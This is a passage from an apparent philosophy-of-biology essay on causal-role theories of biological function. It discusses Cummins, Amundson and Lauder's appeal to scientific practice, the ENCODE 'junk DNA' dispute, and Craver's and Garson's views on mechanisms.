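2. The vesicles travel through the blood to the bone marrow and deliver Met to immature cells there.
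3. Met sets off signals in these cells, which leave the marrow, inflame distant organs, make the blood vessels there leak and help new vessels to grow.
4. These changes prepare places where the cancer can spread, and they also help the original tumour to grow.

Peinado and colleagues tested this partly with mouse models in which the melanomas produced fewer vesicles, none, or vesicles without Met. Disrupting the vesicles reduced tumour growth and spread.

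Delivering a protein is much simpler than colonising a lung, and different in kind. The steps also have to happen in the right order in several parts of the body. By Cummins's measures, this analysis is at least as interesting as the usual account of circulation. Relative to this analysis, the vesicles have the function of delivering Met to the bone marrow.

Goldwasser points out that cancer biologists do talk this way, which makes the counterexample less decisive than it may look. Peinado and colleagues themselves wrote that they had explored the "function" of the vesicles. To that extent the example supports Cummins against anyone who counts only contributions to health as functions. But Goldwasser does not defend Cummins's account. The biologists' claim also applies to defective vesicles that carry no Met, so Goldwasser takes it to be about what the vesicles are *supposed* to do for the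 cancer, which Cummins was not trying to explain.

The marrow cells are a harder case for Cummins. They belong to the patient, and they do as much as the vesicles to prepare other organs for the cancer. Suppose the containing system is the patient's body and the analysed capacity is its susceptibility to the spread of melanoma. The mechanism and the score are the same, but now a function of the marrow cells is to make the lungs easier for cancer to invade. Biologists would be far less willing to say this, and more likely to say that the tumour exploits cells whose function is something else. Cummins cannot explain the difference by explanatory interest, because both ascriptions rest on the same mechanism.

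Millikan quotes all three measures in *Biofunctions*, and still concludes that the point of ascribing a Cummins function depends entirely on one's explanatory interests. This is too strong if "explanatory interests" means whatever an investigator happens to care about. A doctor with a stethoscope may care about heart sounds, but that does not improve Cummins's analysis of the circulatory noise. But Millikan is right about capacities that have complex mechanisms. Circulation and the spread of melanoma both score well, and the measures don't favour either as the capacity to analyse.

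## Amundson and Lauder: judge the account by scientific practice

Cummins's measures leave open which capacity to analyse. The philosopher Ron Amundson and the biologist George Lauder thought this mattered less than critics supposed. They argued that philosophers had been testing Cummins's account against their own intuitions when they should have compared it with what scientists do. They thought that, in practice, scientists already choose sensible things to analyse.

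### Instant lions and real clouds

Amundson and Lauder start from a defence that Millikan and Neander had used for selected-effect functions. In the 1970s philosophers tested theories of function largely against ordinary language. One popular counterexample was the instant lion, which comes into existence by a miracle, with a beating heart. Because the lion has no ancestors, its heart has no function on the selected-effect account, though most people would say it has one. Critics also pointed out that William Harvey knew the heart's function is to pump blood long before anyone had heard of natural selection.

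Millikan and Neander replied that they were not analysing ordinary language. Millikan wanted a theoretical definition, like the definition of gold as the element with atomic number 79. Harvey did not know gold's atomic number either, but gold still had it. Neander wanted to capture what evolutionary biologists mean by "function", and they do not need the word to cover miraculous lions.

Amundson and Lauder accept this defence and ask for the same treatment for causal-role functions:

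1. If a theory of function sets out a concept that some science uses, one should judge it by that science and not by ordinary language.
2. Functional anatomists, who study how the parts of a body work together, use a concept very close to Cummins's.
3. Working scientists do not give functional analyses of clouds, the earth's plates or the weight of a body.
4. So these examples do not count against causal-role functions, just as instant lions do not count against selected effects.

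They support the claim about anatomists well. Anatomists often write about "the evolution of function" without mentioning selection. They mean that a muscle, say, acts differently in one species than in its relatives, and they trace such changes through a family tree just as they trace changes in the shape of a bone. Amundson and Lauder don't want to abolish selected-effect functions, which they say are common in ethology, the study of animal behaviour. Griffiths, in *Function, Homology and Character Individuation*, agrees with them and extends the claim to physiology, developmental biology and molecular biology. He thinks all these fields study causal-role functions unless they turn to specifically evolutionary questions.

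The comparison with instant lions is less convincing, because clouds, unlike instant lions, exist. A chemist's definition of gold can ignore imaginary metals, but it has to exclude pyrite, which is real. Similarly, a definition of causal-role function should give the right answer about clouds, whether or not any scientist has asked about them.

Amundson and Lauder also argue that analyses of such systems would have no interest by Cummins's own measures. They ask whether plate movements are any simpler than earthquakes. The rocks may have a complicated structure, but the explanation of why the earth quakes does not involve much organisation. This seems fair for earthquakes, but less so for the water cycle, which involves several processes that have to happen in the right order. Hydrologists do explain the water supply in this way, step by step, though they don't usually call making rain the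 *function* of clouds. So scientists may avoid the word "function" here, but it is much less clear that they avoid the style of explanation, which is how Cummins defined functions.

### The fish jaw

Amundson and Lauder's main example is a fish that eats snails. An anatomist wants to explain how its jaw crushes things. In Cummins's terms, the jaw is the containing system and crushing is the analysed capacity. One of the analysing capacities is a muscle's capacity to contract and so bring two bones closer together. If the anatomist's account of crushing is appropriate and adequate, and includes this contraction, then bringing the bones together is a function of the muscle.

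This analysis is more interesting for some jaws than for others. Suppose first that the jaw is very simple, with one strong muscle that forces two bones together on whatever lies between them. The muscle's force is not much simpler than the jaw's capacity to crush, nor very different in kind, and the jaw has almost no organisation to describe. Amundson and Lauder call this "a functional analysis of very low value".

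Now suppose that the jaw has many parts and that the muscle is far too weak to do the crushing alone. The jaw crushes by rolling and grinding in three dimensions. The muscle moves one bone in one dimension, to a position where the bone can support part of the grinding. The muscle must also contract at a particular point in the cycle, in coordination with other muscles. Its action is now much simpler than crushing and different in kind, and the organisation of the parts is complicated, so the analysis has high value.

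The example shows why anatomists find some functional analyses more rewarding than others. But the muscle of the simple jaw, like the skull, has an obvious function even though its analysis scores badly. A low score therefore isn't enough to deny a tectonic plate a function, and Amundson and Lauder need another reason for excluding it.

They also use the jaw to argue that functional analysis is independent of purposes. The anatomist may have chosen to study crushing because the fish eats snails, but the analysis does not use this fact. If someone discovered that the fish also uses its jaw to make mating sounds, anatomists might examine the muscle in new situations, but they would not revise their account of its function in crushing.

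This is right once the anatomist has settled on crushing, but the liberality objection is about that choice of capacity. Suppose one species' jaw clicks when it closes and the fish uses the click to attract mates, while another species' jaw clicks in the same way but the click does nothing. The mechanisms are identical, so Cummins's measures give them the same score. Yet an anatomist would have an obvious reason to explain the click only in the first species, because only that fish uses it.

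Amundson and Lauder more or less accept this. They say that anatomists typically choose structures with an important role in the animal's life, and that ecologists and students of animal behaviour suggest which ones to analyse. They regard this as a fact about what motivates anatomists, not as part of the concept of function. Some philosophers, including Alexander Rosenberg, have read Cummins as tacitly relying on purposes. Amundson and Lauder disagree, and say that whatever Cummins intended, *their* concept is free of purposes. But if scientists analyse sensible capacities mainly because they look for ones that are useful to the animal, then usefulness is what excludes the strange functions.

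### Capacities that an animal never uses

The concept that anatomists use can be even more liberal than Cummins's. Walter Bock and Gerd von Wahlert gave the classic account in 1965. They define the *form* of a part, such as a bone or a muscle, as its shape and what it is made of, and its *function* as all the physical and chemical properties that arise from its form and can be described without mentioning the animal's environment. This excludes both evolutionary history and present usefulness, because whether a trait is useful depends on where the animal lives. Anatomists can observe and measure both form and function without any hypothesis about the past.

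Unlike Cummins, Bock and von Wahlert count every capacity of a part as a function, including those the animal never uses. They suggest, for example, that an anatomist might want to test a muscle at 40 per cent of its resting length, even if it never contracts by more than 10 per cent in the animal's life.

Such experiments are worth doing because evolution often puts existing structures to new uses, and a structure can take on a new use only if it already has the necessary capacity. An anatomist who finds out what a muscle *could* do learns what the animal's descendants might use it for. Not every anatomist defines functions so broadly, though. Lauder wrote in 1990 that functions are the *actions* of an organism's parts, and that studying function means studying how animals use their structures.

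On Bock and von Wahlert's definition, making noise is a function of the heart, because the noise is a physical property that arises from the heart's form and one can describe it without mentioning the environment. One doesn't need to construct an analysis of the circulatory noise. So if the practice of anatomists is the standard, the result that critics find absurd is true in a technical sense of "function" that at least some anatomists use. This may be a good answer for anatomy, but it doesn't help Cummins, who wanted to distinguish functions from other effects.

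Bock and von Wahlert make a similar distinction with the term *biological role*. The parts of a jaw work together as a "character complex", and the biological role of the complex is how the animal uses it in its environment. Crushing snails is a biological role of the fish's jaw, but thumping is not a biological role of the heart unless the animal uses the sound. To show that a biological role is also a selected-effect function, one must show that the trait is there because past selection favoured it for the same benefit. What philosophers wanted to call a function is therefore closer to what Bock and von Wahlert call a biological role than to what they call a function.

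### Is natural selection the real filter?

Amundson and Lauder also draw support from Millikan's remark that the only things in our world with interesting Cummins functions are things with proper functions, her term for functions that come from a history of selection. They agree, because they think complex organisation does not arise by luck. Either natural selection produces it, or an organism that is itself a product of selection does, as when people make can openers. Clouds and earthquakes have no such history, so they argue that these lack complex functional organisation.

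This might explain why scientists rarely ascribe functions to lifeless natural things. But it also suggests that Cummins's account gives sensible answers only where the selected-effect account would give them anyway, and that the history of selection explains why the answers are sensible there.

One can reply that the cause of a feature need not be the test for it. Nearly every very tall building has a steel or concrete frame, but people call it tall because of its height. Similarly, selection may be why complex systems exist, but they are suitable for functional analysis because of their complexity, not their origin.

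A more serious problem is that Millikan's observation is about *things* with a history of selection, whereas most of the trouble is about *effects*. Amundson and Lauder make this point themselves when they argue that causal-role functions are not just selected-effect functions under another name. Even if every complex item has a history of selection, selection need not have favoured every causal property of every component. The heart certainly has such a history, but it also thumps. One can therefore use selection as a filter in a weak or a strong way:

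| Effect | Did selection shape the part? | Did selection favour the part for this effect? |
|---|---|---|
| Clouds make rain | No | No |
| The heart thumps | Yes | No |
| Marrow cells help a melanoma to spread | Yes | No |
| A muscle can contract further than it ever does in life | Yes | No |
| The heart pumps blood | Yes | Yes |

If only the part needs a history of selection, clouds no longer have functions, but the heart still has the function of thumping. If selection must have favoured the part for the effect in question, thumping is not a function, but neither are the unused capacities that interest some anatomists. Causal-role functions would then just be the selected-effect functions that parts can still perform.

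Amundson and Lauder rejected the stronger requirement because they thought biologists can rarely tell what selection favoured. One of their examples is the insect wing. In 1985 Kingsolver and Koehl tested models of insects with short wings and found that the wings gave no aerodynamic advantage but did help raise body temperature, which lets muscles contract faster. So selection may first have favoured wings for warming the insect, and favoured them for flying only once they were large enough. Finding out when that happened is practically impossible, and large wings still help insects regulate their temperature.

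Even when biologists know that selection is at work, they may not know which trait it favours. Selection for lizards that can run for longer may also make their hearts heavier, change their body size and increase the number of eggs they lay, because the same genes affect many traits. If anatomists had to establish the history of selection before ascribing a function, they could ascribe very few functions. Amundson and Lauder remark that anatomists can't simply assert what selection favoured, as philosophers regularly do with the heart.

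This is good evidence that anatomists do not use selection to decide what counts as a function. Selection could still be what makes their decisions correct, just as atomic number made people right about which things were gold before anyone knew about atomic numbers. But the selected-effect account also depends on causal roles. Griffiths defines a trait's selected-effect functions as the causal-role functions it had in ancestors that caused selection to favour it. Biologists need to know what a part does before they can ask which of its effects explain its survival.

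### Neander's reply: physiologists describe normal systems

In a 2002 reply, which Griffiths discusses, Neander argued that anatomy and physiology need selected-effect functions. She claimed that any way of dividing organisms into parts has to allow for abnormal examples of each part, and that only classification by selected-effect function does. She thought a heart that cannot pump is still a heart because hearts were selected for pumping. Millikan argued in the same year that a biologically meaningful analysis of causal roles requires already understanding how the system is meant to work.

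Neander later developed the point about physiology. Physiologists study particular animals in order to describe a *type* of system, such as the human circulatory system. Individual bodies vary in too many ways for anyone to describe them all, so physiologists describe a normal system, by which Neander meant one whose parts can do what selection favoured them for. On this view, a textbook account of how the heart contributes to circulation relies on selection even if the textbook never mentions it.

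Amundson and Lauder had already answered the argument about classification. Comparative anatomists classify most body parts by *homology*, sameness due to common ancestry, not by function. For example, "patella" is an anatomical term for a particular bone, which need not cap the knee in every species, whereas "kneecap" is roughly a functional term for something that covers the knee joint. The forelimbs of humans, bats, moles and whales do very different things, but anatomists count them as the same part. They recognise such parts by their structure, position relative to other parts and embryonic development.

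These methods work for abnormal parts too. An anatomist could recognise a vertebrate heart under a microscope even if it were too malformed to pump blood. In mammals and many other vertebrates, special discs connect the muscle cells of the heart electrically, and no other tissue looks the same. Amundson and Lauder concede that this is less helpful for comparing distantly related animals. Someone who knew only vertebrates might be able to recognise a mollusc's heart only by what it does.

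This explains how anatomists can tell that something is a heart, but not how they can tell that it is abnormal. Neander is surely right that physiologists need some notion of a normal heart. But by "normal" they could mean *typical*, that is, working the way most hearts in the species do. They would have to examine many hearts to find out what is typical, but they wouldn't have to study the hearts' ancestors.

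The choice between these notions matters for the liberality objection. A typical heart thumps, so an account of the typical human body can include an analysis of heart sounds. Neander's notion would favour pumping over thumping, because selection did not favour hearts for their noise. But the fact that physiologists describe normal systems does not by itself show that they have her notion in mind.

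### How much of the human genome is functional?

In 2012 biologists began to argue publicly about whether a definition of function was too liberal. The dispute concerned the Encyclopedia of DNA Elements (ENCODE), a large project to find every functional element in the human genome. Less than 2 per cent of the genome codes for proteins. Some of the remaining DNA helps control when and where genes are active, but many biologists thought most of it was "junk DNA", which does nothing for the organism.

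The ENCODE Project Consortium (2012), in *An Integrated Encyclopedia of DNA Elements in the Human Genome*, analysed 1,640 sets of data from 147 types of cell. It defined a functional element as a stretch of DNA that encodes a product, such as a protein, or "displays a reproducible biochemical signature". A stretch counted, for example, if a protein reliably attached itself there. On this definition, the consortium announced that it could assign "biochemical functions for 80% of the genome". The exact figure was 80.4 per cent, but it depended heavily on which signatures one included:

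| What counts | Share of the genome |
|---|---|
| Any ENCODE element, in at least one type of cell | 80.4% |
| DNA that cells copy into RNA | 62% |
| DNA with many chemical marks on the histones, the proteins it is wrapped around | 56.1% |
| All elements except RNA and the broad histone regions | 44.2% |
| DNA that is especially accessible, or to which regulatory proteins bind | 19.4% |
| Only the short sequences that regulatory proteins recognise, or the "footprints" that bound proteins leave | 8.5% |

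The categories overlap, so the percentages do not add up to 80.4.

Evolutionary estimates are far below 80 per cent. If a stretch of DNA matters to an organism's survival or reproduction, selection tends to remove harmful mutations in it, so it changes more slowly than it otherwise would. The consortium's own paper cites estimates that selection constrains 3 to 8 per cent of the genome in this way. *Defining functional DNA elements in the human genome* (Kellis, Wold and colleagues 2014), also by ENCODE scientists, puts the lower bound at 5 per cent and reports that revised methods gave 12 to 15 per cent. It adds that another 4 to 11 per cent, outside the protein-coding regions, may be under constraint specific to the human lineage.

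News reports said that ENCODE had refuted the existence of large amounts of junk DNA. *The Case for Junk DNA* recounts that critics soon replied that the claim rested on an "extremely loose" definition of function. Some used the liberality objection. In 2013, the evolutionary biologist Dan Graur and his colleagues complained that, on a causal-role account, the heart's functions would include making sounds and adding to the body's weight. *Distinguishing between "function" and "effect" in genome biology* (Doolittle, Brunet and colleagues 2014) proposed that all structures in the genome have effects but that biologists should say only some of them have functions. *On causal roles and selected effects* (Doolittle and Brunet 2017) concluded that perhaps 90 per cent of our DNA is biochemically active without contributing to fitness in any way that depends on its sequence.

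Some biologists defended the high figure by questioning the evolutionary estimates. To tell whether DNA has changed unusually slowly, biologists have to compare it with DNA that is not under selection. They often use ancient repeated sequences, many of which were left behind by transposons (pieces of DNA that can copy themselves around the genome). Mattick and Dinger (2013), in *The extent of functionality in the human genome*, objected that this is circular, because it assumes that these sequences have no function. If some of them do, the estimates are too low. Mattick and Dinger also argued that sequences that regulate genes can change more than protein-coding sequences can and still work.

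Other defenders said that the critics had the wrong kind of function in mind. The philosopher Pierre-Luc Germain and colleagues argued in 2014 that ENCODE was looking for causal roles, so its findings had little to do with whether most DNA is junk. They pointed out that DNA can matter to medicine even if selection does not act on it. For example, a mutation that makes people ill in old age may not affect how many children they have. ENCODE scientists argued similarly in their *Reply to Brunet and Doolittle* (2014). They agreed that it is useful to distinguish selected effects from causal roles, said that their catalogue contains both, and noted that variation in both can influence disease.

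But the 2012 definition did not require a causal role in Cummins's sense, since it mentioned neither a containing system nor a capacity to be explained. A stretch of DNA to which a protein reliably binds has a biochemical signature whether or not the binding makes any difference to the cell. The definition is closer to Bock and von Wahlert's, which counts every physical and chemical property that arises from a part's form. Kellis and colleagues give the example of GATA1, a protein that has to bind to certain stretches of DNA to switch on genes in developing red blood cells, but also binds to many other stretches that show no sign of switching anything on. The DNA at all of these sites is functional under the 2012 definition, but the idle sites have no function in gene regulation on Cummins's account, because no adequate explanation of how cells regulate their genes would cite them.

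So the dispute doesn't show that Cummins's account is too liberal for biology, but it is a bigger problem for Amundson and Lauder, who relied on scientists not to ascribe functions too freely. A large group of scientists ascribed them too freely in one of the best-known biology papers of the decade, and other scientists made the same complaint that philosophers had made against Cummins. Appealing to scientific practice can't settle such a dispute, because the scientists disagree about what their practice should be. Kellis and colleagues concede that function has no universal definition and that biochemical signatures are not definitive proof of it.

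Selected-effect functions would not settle the matter by themselves either. Roughly half of the human genome consists of transposons and similar elements, or their remains. Selection favoured these elements because they were good at copying themselves, so they have selected effects. *On causal roles and selected effects* accepts that such "parasitic DNAs" have functions, "but for themselves, not for us". To exclude them, a defender of selected effects has to specify that only benefits to the *organism* matter. The defender then has to choose a containing system too, though selection still limits which effects can count after that choice.

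ENCODE later narrowed its definition. In 2020, *Expanded encyclopaedias of DNA elements in the human and mouse genomes* required an element to specify a molecular product or a biochemical activity "with mechanistic roles in gene or genome regulation". *Perspectives on ENCODE*, from the same year, uses even more cautious wording, describing *candidate* regulatory elements that "may serve functional roles". The new definition does not mention selection, but it still excludes the idle GATA1 sites because they play no part in the mechanism that regulates genes.

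## Craver: functions as places in an organised mechanism

Under ENCODE's newer definition, an element has a function if it has a role in the mechanism that regulates genes. The philosopher Carl Craver had already proposed a similar general account of functions in *Role Functions, Mechanisms, and Hierarchy* (2001). He agrees with Cummins that a part's function is what it contributes to a larger system. But he requires the system to be a mechanism, and he thinks that a full statement of the function has to say how the part fits in with the other parts.

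### What Cummins's measures leave out

Craver thinks that Cummins's three measures point to "symptoms" of an interesting analysis. For example, a wide gap between what the parts can do and what the whole can do is a sign that the parts work together, but it doesn't show what working together involves. Cummins also didn't define "less sophisticated". Craver suggests that parts may be less sophisticated than the whole simply because they are parts, in which case this measure would exclude very little.

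He therefore concentrates on organisation. Cummins's word for this, "programmed", covers many kinds of system, including purely formal ones. Craver considers only mechanisms, using a definition he had published the year before with Peter Machamer and Lindley Darden. A mechanism consists of entities and activities, organised so that they produce regular changes from a starting condition to a finishing one. In the circulatory system, the entities include the heart, kidneys and veins, and the activities include pumping and filtering.

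The flow charts Cummins had in mind can show the order of the tasks without showing what carries them out, and by 1983 he sometimes left the parts out of his analyses. Craver thinks such diagrams are useful rough drafts but often too sketchy to show how anything could perform the tasks. A box labelled "pump" doesn't show how big the pump must be, where it must sit or how fast it must beat. Craver defines a *mechanistic role function* as a part's contribution to a mechanism, specified by the part's place in the mechanism's organisation.

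### A glass of gin

To explain what organisation is, Craver starts with wholes that lack it. Wimsatt (1997), in *Aggregativity*, gives four conditions that a property of a whole must meet to be a mere aggregate, that is, nothing more than the sum of the parts' properties. Craver compares a glass of neat gin, which has a certain volume, with the circulatory system, which delivers oxygen and calories to the tissues:

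| Condition for a mere aggregate | The volume of the gin | The delivery of oxygen and calories |
|---|---|---|
| Rearranging the parts or swapping them makes no difference | Met: stirring the gin leaves its volume the same | Not met: a kidney cannot pump blood and a heart cannot filter it |
| Adding or removing parts changes only the amount | Met: the volume rises as you pour and falls as you sip | Not met: without its heart, the system stops delivering anything |
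| Taking the whole apart and putting it back together makes no difference | Met: you can pour the gin into two glasses and back again | Not met: the system stops working when its parts come apart, and may not start again |
| The parts do not help or hinder one another in ways that affect the property | Met: one spoonful of gin does nothing to the next | Not met: the heart drives blood through the vessels, and valves stop it flowing back |

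Volume is an imperfect example because, as Wimsatt (2006) notes in *Aggregate, composed, and evolved systems*, it fails the last condition when one substance dissolves in another. For instance, pure alcohol and water take up less room together than apart. Of the examples he lists there, he considers only mass a true aggregate.

The heart's contribution to the weight of the body, Sober's example, is therefore an even clearer case than the gin. The heart adds its own weight wherever it sits and whatever the other organs do, so there is no mechanism for it to have a place in, and Craver can deny that it has a mechanistic role in making the body weigh what it does. Cummins could give this analysis the lowest possible score, but it was unclear whether a low score made the function ascription false. Craver allows that there may be other kinds of role function, but says that anyone who proposes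 one must explain what kind of organisation it involves.

Craver's account also does better with the skull, which has an obvious function but scored badly on Cummins's measures. A skull protects the brain only if it surrounds it, and the same bone in pieces would give no protection. The skull's contribution therefore depends on organisation, though of a simple kind.

### How much organisation is enough?

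Excluding aggregates doesn't exclude much, because very few properties are aggregates. A true aggregate would have to meet Wimsatt's conditions however the system was divided, which he calls an "almost impossibly strong demand". Even the stability of a pile of rocks depends on how the rocks fit together. A pile of rocks isn't a mechanism in Craver's sense, because it doesn't do anything, but very simple things can be. Povich and Craver, in *Mechanistic Levels, Reduction, and Emergence*, mention two stacked toothpicks that can catapult a raisin, which neither toothpick could do alone. They treat an aggregate as the limiting case in which organisation falls to zero. Organisation is therefore a matter of degree, as explanatory interest was for Cummins.

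Some aggregates seem to have parts with functions. Wimsatt describes several amplifiers connected in a row, each of which multiplies the strength of a signal by a fixed factor. The total amplification is the product of these factors, so it stays the same if you change the order of the amplifiers. In the ideal case, it meets all four of Wimsatt's conditions for aggregativity, but each amplifier surely has the function of amplifying the signal.

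Wimsatt's own discussion suggests a reply. The amplification looks like an aggregate only because we have assumed that the amplifiers stay in a row and that nobody cuts one in half. If we connect them in a branching network, it matters which one goes where. So the amplifiers are organised, but the test reveals this only if we consider the right rearrangements.

Craver's account doesn't exclude clouds either, because the order and location of the steps in the water cycle matter. Craver says explicitly that talk of adaptation need not apply to the containing system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) uses the greenhouse effect as one of its main examples of a mechanism. If the greenhouse effect is a mechanism, clouds can also be part of a mechanism that waters the earth.

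The ten horizontal slices of the heart can't swap places, so the heart's pumping is not an aggregate of what the slices do. But philosophers who write about mechanisms have another reason for preferring valves and chambers, which comes from the economist Herbert Simon. Simon thought that a good division of a system puts the boundaries where interactions are weakest, so that the things inside a component affect one another more than they affect anything outside. Slicing the heart cuts through muscle that contracts together. According to the encyclopedia, we don't have to respect such boundaries, but if we ignore them we will have trouble finding simple generalisations about how the parts interact. This makes the slices a poor choice of parts, though it doesn't quite show that they have no functions.

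### Organisation as evidence

Craver distinguishes active, spatial and temporal organisation. Active organisation concerns which parts act on which others. Spatial organisation includes the parts' sizes, shapes and positions, and temporal organisation includes the order, rate and duration of what they do.

The heart's shape lets it work like a bellows, taking in blood and pushing it out. Its size suits the vessels on either side, so it can deliver regular volumes at a suitable rate and pressure. It is also in the right place, between the veins that bring blood in and the arteries that take it away. The timing matters too. Blood from the body goes first to the lungs, where it picks up oxygen, then back to the heart, and then out to the body. William Harvey's 1628 book on the circulation of the blood described both the layout and the timing.

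These facts are evidence for or against a proposed role. A part can't have the role if it is in the wrong place, cut off from the parts it is supposed to affect, or too slow. Scientists can also test a role by removing the part, moving it or putting something else in its place. Wimsatt's conditions involve the same operations, and an aggregate would survive all of them.

Craver later proposed a more exact test, which he and Povich describe. A part belongs to a mechanism if you can change what the whole does by intervening on the part, and change what the part does by intervening on the whole. For example, slowing the heart reduces blood flow to the tissues, and making the whole system work harder, as exercise does, speeds up the heart. The thump fails this test because the blood would circulate as before if someone could muffle the sound without affecting the heartbeat.

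However, a part can fail the test and still belong to the mechanism. Povich and Craver mention the walls around an engine's pistons, which may not change at all while the engine runs, and redundant parts, which one can alter without affecting the whole. Cummins's left kidney is an example of redundancy. According to the encyclopedia, Craver, Stuart Glennan and Povich suggested in 2021 that lying on a causal path between a mechanism's input and its output makes something a component. This gives a better reason for excluding the thump, because nothing that happens later in the circulation depends on the sound.

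### Three descriptions of one activity

Craver gives four ways of describing what the heart does in the circulatory system:

- It delivers oxygen and calories to the body.
- It pumps blood round the circulatory system.
- It expels blood.
- It contracts.

The heart can't deliver oxygen if there is none in the blood. It can't pump blood round the system without suitable vessels, and it can't expel blood without blood. Descriptions of the heart as doing these things are all *contextual*, because they mention things outside it, though some mention more than others. But the heart can contract by itself, as Craver notes, so "it contracts" is an *isolated* description.

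One can also describe how the contractions of the heart's muscles make the whole organ contract, which Craver calls a *constitutive* description. Contextual, isolated and constitutive descriptions can all describe the same activity. A contextual description relates the activity to the larger mechanism it belongs to, an isolated description considers the activity alone, and a constitutive description describes the mechanism that produces it.

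The distinction reveals an ambiguity in Cummins's claim that a function is a capacity singled out by its role in an analysis. This could mean that the heart's function is the capacity itself, contracting, or the role that singles it out, such as delivering oxygen. Craver thinks a complete description should include both. Someone may know that spark plugs make sparks without knowing what the sparks do in an engine, or know that a part has a certain role without knowing what the part does to fill that role.

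The distinction between isolated and contextual descriptions also helps to show why a part can have so many Cummins functions. The heart's contraction circulates the blood, closes the valves with a thump and warms the body. The isolated description is the same in each case, but the contextual descriptions differ because they place the contraction in different mechanisms. For Craver, these are separate roles, and one has to specify the mechanism to say which is meant.

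Mechanisms can be nested. Muscles are parts of the heart, which is part of the circulatory system, and each has its own mechanism. Craver holds that fully integrating an activity into such a hierarchy requires all three descriptions of it. He therefore regards discovering a part's role as a scientific achievement. The discovery explains what the part is for by showing where it fits, without implying that the role caused the part to be there.

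The levels exist only within a particular hierarchy. Povich and Craver say it makes no sense to ask whether hippocampi, brain regions important for memory, are at a higher or lower level than horses. The two are not parts of one mechanism. So there is no universal ordering of levels that we could use to decide where a hierarchy should end.

### What goes at the top

Craver says that a hierarchy "tops off" in whatever activity someone wants to understand, build, control or predict. In 1986 the philosopher William Bechtel had proposed looking at three levels: the components, the whole system, and the environment in which the system is adaptive or not. Craver agrees that one should look beyond the system, but does not think its activities have to be adaptive. His examples of activities with mechanisms at several levels include heart disease, high blood pressure and hardening of the arteries.

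Craver's account therefore gives roles to things that contribute to disease, and he mentions the role of cholesterol in heart attacks. The bone marrow cells that help a melanoma to spread also have a mechanistic role. Their mechanism is highly organised, so a requirement that mechanisms be organised cannot exclude it.

Whether the heart's noise has a role depends on which mechanism is being considered. It has none in circulation, but Craver accepts that it may have one in a diagnostic mechanism that includes a doctor with a stethoscope, or in the development of a fetus's hearing. The circulatory noise Cummins described is close to an aggregate. But on a fuller physiological account, the heart's valves have a mechanistic role in producing the noise, whether or not the noise is useful.

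Craver does not regard this liberality as a fault. He thinks a role seems absurd only when people do not share the background assumptions that would make sense of it. For example, giving the heart's noise a role seems absurd to people who can't think of a mechanism to which the noise contributes, or of one that matters, but it stops seeming absurd once someone mentions the stethoscope.

This works well for noise but badly for disease. Everyone knows that heart attacks happen and matter, and many people know that cholesterol contributes to them. Yet they would not say that causing heart attacks is a function of cholesterol, and their reluctance can't be due to a lack of imagination or interest.

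### Must a mechanism serve a function?

Garson thinks Craver's idea of a mechanism leaves out what Garson calls the functional sense of the word, in which something is a mechanism for an activity only if that activity is its function. In this sense, the heart is part of a mechanism for circulating blood, but there is no mechanism for heart disease, which occurs when the mechanism for circulation breaks down.

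If Craver had to use "mechanism" in this sense, his account would have a problem, because one would need to know the function of the whole before one could call it a mechanism and assign functions to its parts. Cummins had found the same problem in Hempel's appeal to "proper working order". Garson avoids it by taking the function of the whole from a different theory. In 2013 he allowed several bases for that function, including past selection, present contributions to fitness and, for artefacts, design. His more recent *Putting History Back into Mechanisms* argues that every plausible theory of functions is at least tacitly historical, so whether something is a mechanism depends on its history too.

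Garson's evidence comes partly from the way biologists write. They say that addictive drugs "hijack" or "usurp" mechanisms in the brain, and that Alzheimer's disease impairs the mechanisms of memory. They also write about mechanisms *for* diseases, but he thinks this is often shorthand. He cites research on a mechanism of cancer's spread that turned out to be about what makes cells elastic. Elasticity is useful to healthy cells, and cancer takes advantage of it.

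He also argues that his approach makes for better medicine. An embryo's neural tube can fail to fold in several ways, which lead to different birth defects, including anencephaly and spina bifida. Researchers who looked for a separate mechanism for each defect might never connect them. If they started with the mechanism for normal folding, they could explain several defects at once and predict others by asking where else the folding could fail. There are far more ways for a body to go wrong than to go right, so it is more efficient to begin with the healthy case.

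A further argument is that mechanisms can break. A broken mechanism for memory is still a mechanism for memory, even though it can't produce memories. Garson complains that the usual definitions don't allow this, because they define a mechanism by what it does. Craver's partial answer was that we can recognise a broken kidney by its position, shape and connections, and then give it the role that kidneys generally have in the type of mechanism we want to understand. The philosopher Beate Krickel similarly suggests that a mechanism is broken when it departs from its regular pattern. Garson replies that some memory loss is statistically normal in old age, and that nobody thinks the geyser Old Faithful is broken when it fails to erupt on time.

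Craver's best reply is that he doesn't need Garson's sense of "mechanism". According to the encyclopedia, many philosophers now use a minimal definition, on which a mechanism for a phenomenon consists of parts whose activities and interactions are organised so as to be responsible for it. They deliberately dropped the requirement that the phenomenon be a function. Garson accepts that "mechanism" has more than one sense, and that diseases have mechanisms if the word just means a chain of causes and effects. Craver can require the chain to be organised without requiring it to serve a function, so his account isn't circular.

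This notion is also useful for explaining some diseases. It makes sense to describe anencephaly as a failure, because part of the neural tube does not close. But saying that something has broken down in a patient with melanoma does little to explain how the cancer spreads. To explain that, we have to describe what the tumour, the marrow cells and the blood vessels do, and in what order. Garson allows that a tumour can have mechanisms with functions *for the tumour*, such as those that help it resist treatment. But the explanation also has to include the patient's own cells, and on Garson's view their part in the cancer's spread is not one of their functions.

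Craver can add that people choose which phenomenon to explain, but the facts then determine what contributes to it. The encyclopedia stresses this point, and Garson agrees.

Garson also admits that his view of mechanisms is consistent with a causal-role theory of functions. Medical researchers want to make people well, so they would put healthy activities at the top of their hierarchies and could still explain diseases as breakdowns. He still objects, mainly that the theory allows too many functions, which is the liberality objection. If aliens wanted to kill us with a toxic gas, he argues, then relative to their interests a function of human lungs would be to put the gas into our blood.

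He also gives the real example of pest toxicologists, who study how to poison insects and other pests. Judging by their journals, they think of pesticides as disrupting the pest's functions, and they recognise much the same functions as other biologists do, despite their different interests. On a causal-role account, one might have expected them to treat a pest's body as a mechanism for absorbing poison.

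Craver could reply that he is talking about *roles*. A toxicologist can sensibly describe an enzyme's role in a poisoning, just as a cardiologist can describe cholesterol's role in a heart attack. Craver claims only that Cummins captured one important sense of "function", which is close to Millikan's "functions as". On this reading, Craver's account explains much about what it is to have a role, and roles in disease are not a problem for it. But when toxicologists write that a poison disrupts an insect's functions, they are using the word in a sense that he has not explained.

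## Davies: functions only in hierarchical systems

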